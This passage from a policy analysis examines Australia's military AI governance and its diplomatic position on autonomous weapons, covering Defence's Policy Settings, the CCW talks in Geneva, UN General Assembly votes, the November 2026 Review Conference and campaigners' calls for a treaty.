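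The most practical criticism comes from inside the Army, in a 2026 opinion article on The Cove, its website for professional discussion. It describes an officer who receives a target recommendation from an ally's AI system, has ninety seconds to decide, and asks a legal adviser whether they are working to the ally's standard or Australia's. According to the article, the policy "does not yet define the operational standard", and Defence is still reviewing the military doctrine that could supply one.

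The article proposes that Defence publish a grid of standards that vary with the stage of targeting, the time available and the AI's role. An officer choosing a control model would find this much more useful than the word "appropriate". The article also proposes that Defence decide when an updated model needs a new legal review, and that units test their own procedures in the meantime, such as requiring a second officer to approve the riskiest strikes.

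### What Defence is still building

Defence acknowledges that the work is unfinished. In the Policy Settings, it promises to strengthen existing controls or create new ones "as needed", and gives much of this work to the Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre, which it set up in 2024. The centre's tasks include AI strategy, training a professional workforce and developing ways to monitor whether staff comply with the policy. Defence published its rules before it had finished a system for checking compliance. It set no date for finishing that system and did not promise to publish the results. Parliamentary committees and the Auditor-General can examine Defence's use of AI, but the policy does not require them to.

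Two officials, Paul Robards and Andrew Seedhouse, have since described some of the controls in use on a defence podcast, as Veñegas reported in *From hardware to algorithms* in August 2026. They said AI should give commanders options that they can trace back to the source data. Defence tests experimental systems on ranges with physical limits on what the systems can do, and keeps office systems in isolated test environments until they pass vetting. They also said commanders keep the final say. That is stricter than the Policy Settings, which leave the control model to the Accountable Officer.

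Outside experts have also begun to work out the details. *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, by Assaad, Dorsey and Renic, brought together articles on procurement, testing and legal review in a special issue of the Army's journal. Dorsey was an early critic of the Call. The articles may influence Defence's rules but are not binding.

No implementing rules from after March 2026 are publicly known. The Australian Department of Defence may have unpublished rules, since its earlier instructions on weapons reviews became public through a freedom-of-information request. In April 2026, the department's web page on AI governance summarised the three requirements, linked to the Policy Settings and gave an email address for the AI Centre.

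## Does the endorsement fit Australia's position on autonomous weapons?

The endorsement fits Australia's position on autonomous weapons well. Australia has relied on existing law and shared principles for both autonomous weapons and military AI in general, and it has not publicly backed a new treaty. The endorsement and the position are both harder to reconcile with Foreign Minister Penny Wong's statement to the UN Security Council in September 2025 that machines must never take decisions of life and death.

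### Two subjects, two sets of talks

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. One example is a loitering munition that circles over an area until its sensors find a tank, then dives at it. Governments discuss such weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 members. It restricts weapons that cause needless suffering to soldiers or strike civilians indiscriminately. Its members have added five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon, and many states want a sixth on autonomous weapons.

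Autonomous weapons are discussed separately from military AI in general largely for historical reasons. The CCW's members took up autonomous weapons in 2013 and held expert meetings on them in each of the next three years, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal group of governmental experts followed, and the first REAIM summit left such weapons to it. The CCW would in any case be poorly suited to discussing software that schedules repairs. The separation works less well for software that recommends targets, because it may determine who is killed even though a human still fires the weapon.

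The CCW decides by consensus, so any country can block an agreement, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains. A country can also hold up the talks over procedure. The annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026), a transcript of a preparatory meeting that September, Russia accepts the rules of procedure only if campaign groups make no accusations against states. The advantage of consensus is that any agreement includes the United States, Russia and China.

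### What Australia wants from Geneva

Australia's *General exchange of views* (2025), filed two weeks after the 31-minute meeting, describes the CCW as "equipped to address new weapons technologies" and promises that Australia will do its "utmost" for the expert group. A separate paragraph, which begins "Outside of the CCW", covers military AI and "acknowledges" the wider work, including REAIM. This is muted language for a forum Australia had called preeminent three months earlier, though diplomats writing to the CCW had little reason to praise another forum. Australia also complained that "obstructionist tactics" had prevented proper debate for years and said they must cease, but it did not suggest going elsewhere if they continued.

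Governments of both main parties have held this view. Australia called the CCW the appropriate forum in *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (Australian Permanent Mission in Geneva, 2018), and it asked for the expert group to continue, according to a United Nations record from the General Assembly's 2023 session.

On 12 May 2025 Australia argued, on behalf of 21 states including itself, that work on autonomous weapons should stay with the CCW expert group in Geneva. It was speaking in New York at informal consultations that the General Assembly had called outside the CCW, and which 96 states attended. In the Australian Mission to the United Nations' *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Sean Minehan, a second secretary, said that a process outside the expert group "would take us backwards rather than forwards". He argued that the group had the necessary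 military, technical and legal expertise, that countries that had not joined the CCW could observe it, and that it offered the best chance of an outcome every state might accept.

Most of the other 20 states were European, and the rest included Canada, Japan and South Korea. Their joining the statement doesn't mean they oppose a treaty. France joined, but at a later session, in September 2026, its delegate accepted that the group's next task could be to negotiate an instrument, according to the United Nations transcript. Brazil and New Zealand, which want binding rules soon, also want to make them within the CCW. A state's preference for Geneva therefore doesn't show whether it wants a treaty.

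*Australia and Autonomous Weapons* (2025), by SafeGround, the non-profit that coordinates the Australian campaign against such weapons, reports that Australia "insists new international law is not required". Australia's own statements are less explicit. The joint statement affirmed that humanitarian law applies to all weapons and that humans must remain responsible for using them, but Australia neither called for a treaty nor rejected one in that statement or in the November paper.

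Neither document presents legal reviews as the main safeguard. Readers have to infer this from Australia's efforts, chiefly the expert workshops on Article 36 reviews it has run since 2023.

### The vote of November 2025

On 6 November 2025 the General Assembly's First Committee adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons for the third year running, with 156 states in favour, 5 against and 8 abstaining. Stop Killer Robots, the international campaign to which SafeGround belongs, lists the sponsors in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). They include New Zealand, the Philippines, Kiribati, Tonga and Vanuatu, but not Australia.

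Stop Killer Robots does not give each state's vote. Australia was very probably among the 156 states that voted for the text, since only 13 opposed it or abstained, and the text suited Australia. The committee urged the CCW's members to finish their work "with a view to future negotiation" but did not order further consultations in New York. The campaign called this "modest". A country that wanted the talks to stay in Geneva could vote for the text without committing itself to a treaty.

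SafeGround alleges that Australia was less helpful the year before and was among the states that tried to narrow the 2024 resolution. It gives no details, but the allegation is plausible. In May 2025 Australia and its partners welcomed the sponsors' assurance that the consultations would support the expert group's mandate.

### The talks in 2026

The expert group completed its three-year mandate with a consensus report dated 4 September 2026. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, told the preparatory meeting that states had agreed for the first time on a description of lethal autonomous weapons. He said they had also agreed that using one lawfully requires control and human judgement. The Red Cross welcomed a passage affirming that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. States had accepted that idea in Geneva in 2019, and Australia endorsed a similar statement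 at the REAIM summit in Seoul.

The group removed much of the detail to reach consensus. According to the United Nations transcript, Brazil regretted the loss of wording on reliability, predictability and traceability, and Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Ireland regretted that the group had dropped legal reviews of weapons after modification.

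That omission matters especially for Australia, because its Policy Settings also leave open which changes to a weapon require a new review. The gap weakens any claim that legal reviews under existing law are enough, even if the group simply needed more time on this point, as the American delegate said.

Meanwhile, the number of states that had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft rose from 46 in November 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025), to more than 70 by August 2026, according to the campaign's briefing *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). Australia is probably not one of them. The 2026 briefing does not name the states, but Australia did not say it was ready in its November 2025 paper, although four more countries had done so at the annual meeting two weeks earlier.

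Of the 70 or so states, 66 belonged to the CCW, enough on paper to call a negotiating conference without consensus. Under Article 8 of the convention, any member can propose a new protocol in writing, and a conference must follow if a majority of members, meaning at least 65, agrees. But the states that were ready to negotiate were not necessarily ready to do so against the wishes of the United States and Russia, and many probably hoped to bring both along.

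The CCW's five-yearly Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026 and overran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations. By midweek, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to the headline of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened. He writes for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but his account is the most detailed. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. A clear majority then supported a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening its main parts were all in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, under the draft,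 states would still "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone.

States now have until 2028 to draw up an instrument by consensus. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the rules could be binding or optional. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that it might seem to fall short.

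It is unclear what Australia said at the conference, as neither ABC News nor Løvold mentions it. More than two dozen states spoke at the September session on autonomous weapons, but Australia did not. New Zealand, which was not listed as an endorser of the Call in 2023, spoke in favour of a binding treaty in September and helped propose negotiations in November.

The year's results only partly supported Australia's confidence in the CCW talks in Geneva. Singapore made the best case for the talks in September, when it warned that a premature treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons stayed outside. In the CCW, those states did accept a common description of the weapons and a requirement of human control. But the November result was close to what SafeGround had predicted in 2025, when it said the CCW could make "no decisive progress".

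Australia's own record also suggests that a forum can produce something useful without every major power. Australia joined the convention banning anti-personnel mines, although the United States, Russia and China never did. States negotiated that convention outside the CCW in 1997, after consensus there had produced only partial limits. In its November 2025 paper, Australia praised the convention and reaffirmed an "unwavering commitment" to ending the suffering that these mines cause.

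### "Never delegated to machines"

In her *Statement to the UN Security Council Open Debate* (2025), Australian Foreign Minister Wong said that "decisions of life and death must never be delegated to machines". She argued that human judgement and conscience had so far restrained nuclear war, and that AI has no conscience and cannot be held accountable. She wanted states to "set the rules and establish the norms". She praised REAIM for bringing countries together but did not name a treaty.

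Whether Australia's endorsement is consistent with declining to back a treaty on autonomous weapons depends on who decides when such a weapon kills. Suppose an officer launches a loitering munition programmed to attack tanks inside a marked area for two hours. It finds a tank and destroys it, killing the crew.

One could say that the officer made the decision by choosing the kind of target, the place and the time. Wong's principle would then allow the weapon. Existing law already governs the officer's choice, so Australia could hold the principle and see no need for a treaty. But one could also say that the machine made the decision, which was to kill this particular crew. The principle would then forbid the weapon, but existing law does not clearly forbid it if the weapon can distinguish a tank from a bus and the officer takes proper precautions. A government that held this stricter view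 would need a new rule, although it could start with one for its own forces.

Australia has not said which view it holds, but its conduct suggests the looser one. Defence's Policy Settings, published six months after the speech, set no minimum level of human control even for decisions to kill. In November 2024, a parliamentary committee reported that the government was giving priority to acquiring "autonomous weapons systems" with its AUKUS partners, Britain and the United States. So the speech is compatible with Australian policy only if "never" is read as ruling out very little.

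Nuclear weapons are a clearer test, because Australia relies on American ones for protection. Wong warned the Council about AI in nuclear weapons, and Australia had already endorsed the paragraph in the Seoul Blueprint on keeping humans involved in decisions to use them. The General Assembly then adopted resolution 80/23 on AI and nuclear weapons. Australia does not mention the resolution in its November paper, and how it voted remains unclear. Given Wong's speech, an abstention would need explaining.

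### Parliament and the campaigners

The committee that described the plans for autonomous weapons examined these weapons and AI during a wider inquiry into Defence's annual report. According to the Parliament of Australia's (2024) summary of 19 November, members wanted the armed forces to integrate both fully, in compliance with humanitarian law. They recommended that Defence set up frameworks to test systems thoroughly before deployment, train personnel to understand their limits, address automation bias and keep carrying out legal reviews. They also wanted Australia to keep contributing to international discussions on AI policy. Their published recommendations include neither a treaty nor a list of weapons that Australia should renounce.

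The Parliament of Australia listed no government response as of August 2025. The Policy Settings later partly met some of the recommendations by requiring testing and training, but they don't address automation bias.

Campaigners think Australia should go much further. One group, SafeGround, wants a treaty with a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control, and regulate the rest. SafeGround argues that Australia particularly needs these limits because it is developing autonomous systems itself, including the Ghost Bat aircraft with Boeing and the Ghost Shark submarine with Anduril. It also cites a survey in which Australian officer cadets were less willing to deploy alongside autonomous systems when humans had less control over them. Clear limits might therefore help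 the armed forces to use the technology, as well as restrain its use.

Neither SafeGround nor Stop Killer Robots attacks REAIM by name in these publications, but their argument also applies to it: a government can endorse one voluntary text after another, cite each as evidence of responsibility, and never accept a limit that would stop it from fielding a weapon. Australia's record fits this description, since none of the four military AI texts it has endorsed prohibits any autonomous weapon.

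But the record does not show that the pledges caused the reluctance. Australia already preferred the CCW's slow approach in 2018, five years before the Call to Action. Voluntary pledges also do not prevent a country from seeking binding rules. Austria endorsed the third REAIM text in 2026 and proposed treaty negotiations the same year, so Australia could do both.

As far as is known, the government has not replied to SafeGround. The closest it has come is the argument in the joint statement of May 2025 that leaving the expert group would set the work back. That argument was easier to defend when the group might still have led to negotiations in 2026.
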